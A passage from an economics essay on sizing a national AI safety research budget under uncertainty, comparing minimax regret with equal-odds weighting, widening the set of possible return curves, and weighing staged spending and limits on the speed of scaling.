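where t runs over all the budgets that society could have chosen. For the exponential and the power law, this gives 1.38% of income, or about $430 billion a year for the United States. It is also the budget that a person would choose after giving the exponential a 30% chance. In Manski's own example, a planner who doesn't know which of two medical treatments is better gives each to some of the patients, so that neither mistake can harm everyone. An intermediate safety budget limits the damage in much the same way.

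Minimizing maximum regret gives a lower budget here than equal odds do, but it led to a stricter policy in a recent climate study. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026) combines published assumptions about growth, warming, damage and the cost of cutting emissions into 100 models. The policy with the smallest maximum regret reaches net zero emissions in 2050, nearly thirty years before the policy chosen by weighting every model equally. Emitting 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much causes about fifteen times as much maximum regret as emitting the same amount too little.

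Underspending is also the worse mistake in the safety example. But giving the curves equal odds brings the budget so close to the one for the exponential curve that overspending becomes the larger danger, so minimax regret lowers the budget. In the climate models, doing too little is apparently still the larger danger after averaging.

Gan has applied minimax regret to AI safety, though to a narrower choice. A regulator fixes the shares of a company's computing power that go to safety, capability research and customers, without knowing how safety research works. Gan considers 13 possibilities, which differ in how productive the research is and how well it carries over to stronger models, among other things. In the ten where safety work doesn't speed up AI progress, the chosen rule adds at most 0.28 percentage points of catastrophe risk compared with the best rule tested. When safety work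 does speed up progress, the added risk can reach 5.9 points in the main case. Finding out whether safety work speeds up progress would then be worth more than finding out whether the research is weak.

The regrets are small because Gan caps in advance what customers can lose, and within that cap roughly the same rule is best whether safety research is strong or weak. They don't carry over to the choice of a safety budget, where society has to choose the total and the best total depends heavily on how strong the research is. A rule with low regret can also leave a high risk of catastrophe. If danger continues after the period of rapid development, Gan's chosen rule leaves a 99.25% chance of catastrophe, and no other rule he tests would do much better.

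### Which curves to consider

All of these rules need a list of possible curves. The exponential and the power law are on the list here mainly because economists find them convenient, and the true curve may be one that nobody has thought of. Dominitz and Manski point out that decision theory requires the list in advance and deals only with "known unknowns".

A planner could respond by admitting every curve that has diminishing returns and matches today's risk and elasticity. Let x be the spending added to today's budget. In the worst case for overspending, returns vanish immediately after today's budget, and society wastes all of x. In the worst case for underspending, the return drops at once to a lower level but stays there until the risk has gone, and society stops too early. The largest regret of this second kind is

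(√(B·δ_c) − √x)²

where B·δ_c is the value of removing the whole risk, or 12.2% of income. The two regrets are equal when x is a quarter of that value, which makes the budget 3.06% of income, or about $950 billion a year for the United States. Either mistake would then cost 3.05% of income.

This is more than twice the budget for the exponential and the power law alone, and more than the exponential's own best budget. The increase comes from curves on which each dollar buys about two dollars' worth of safety up to a budget of 6.1%. The same longer list of curves lowers the budget under Lashkari's rule. The rule now recommends no increase in spending, because in the worst case further spending doesn't help.

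Minimax regret can't be used to choose a budget if the threshold could lie anywhere, because every budget up to 12.2% of income has the same maximum regret. Whatever society spends in that range, the threshold might lie just beyond it, and society would then forgo the whole 12.2% by stopping short. To choose a budget, a planner has to decide which thresholds are plausible, which requires the probability judgements that minimax regret was meant to avoid.

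### Raising spending in stages

Society can adjust the budget as it learns, rather than set it once for all ten years. Lashkari's discussion includes a version of the problem in which society chooses spending and the use of AI each year, and both affect what it knows the next year. Learning at the start whether the exponential or the power law was true would avoid the equal-odds budget's average regret, which is 0.84% of income a year, or about $260 billion for the United States.

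*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* also estimates how much customers lose when a regulator doesn't know how productive safety research is. A regulator who promises to keep the monthly hazard below a ceiling has to plan for the lowest productivity it can't rule out. At the lowest productivity for which one policy keeps that promise, customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. If the regulator could show that research was as productive as Gan's fitted rate implies, the smallest loss under a similar policy would be 4.1%.

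A staged budget can start large. Suppose two years of experience would reveal the right curve, and each year's spending reduces only that year's share of the risk. Starting at 0.12% of income would cost an average of 1.5% of income a year over the decade if the exponential curve proved right, while starting at 1.85% would cost less than 0.3% a year on either curve. A low start is safer if the risk depends on total spending over the decade, because society could catch up by spending about 3.1% of income in each of the remaining eight years. Catching up works only if the field can absorb the money and the danger doesn't arrive before the end of the decade.

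A government also learns very little from small spending increases, and if there is a threshold, it can see poor results and stop too soon. The first stage has to be large enough to make a visible difference. In the worked example, that means at least a tenfold increase, to about $31 billion a year in the United States.

There may not be enough time for this, because the period of rapid development in Gan's scenario lasts only 18 months. In that time, a larger budget would have to attract researchers, their results would have to change how companies build models, and the effects would have to appear in incident counts or tests. By then, the evidence might describe models that nobody used any more.

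Slowing AI development would help evidence about its risks keep pace with it. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a company that learns about a dangerous technology both by scaling it up and by waiting. Because scaling up is irreversible in their model, restraint today preserves the option of stopping later. They prove that a cap on the speed of scaling, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in, gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the company learns and however much it discounts harm to others. They also show that the result holds when delay allows more time for safety research.

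Their reason for going slowly applies much less to safety spending. A government can cut a wasteful research programme the following year, but it can't undo a catastrophe that a useful one would have prevented. If the evidence is likely to arrive too late to guide a second stage, the first stage is effectively the whole budget, and society should choose its size as if it had only one chance.
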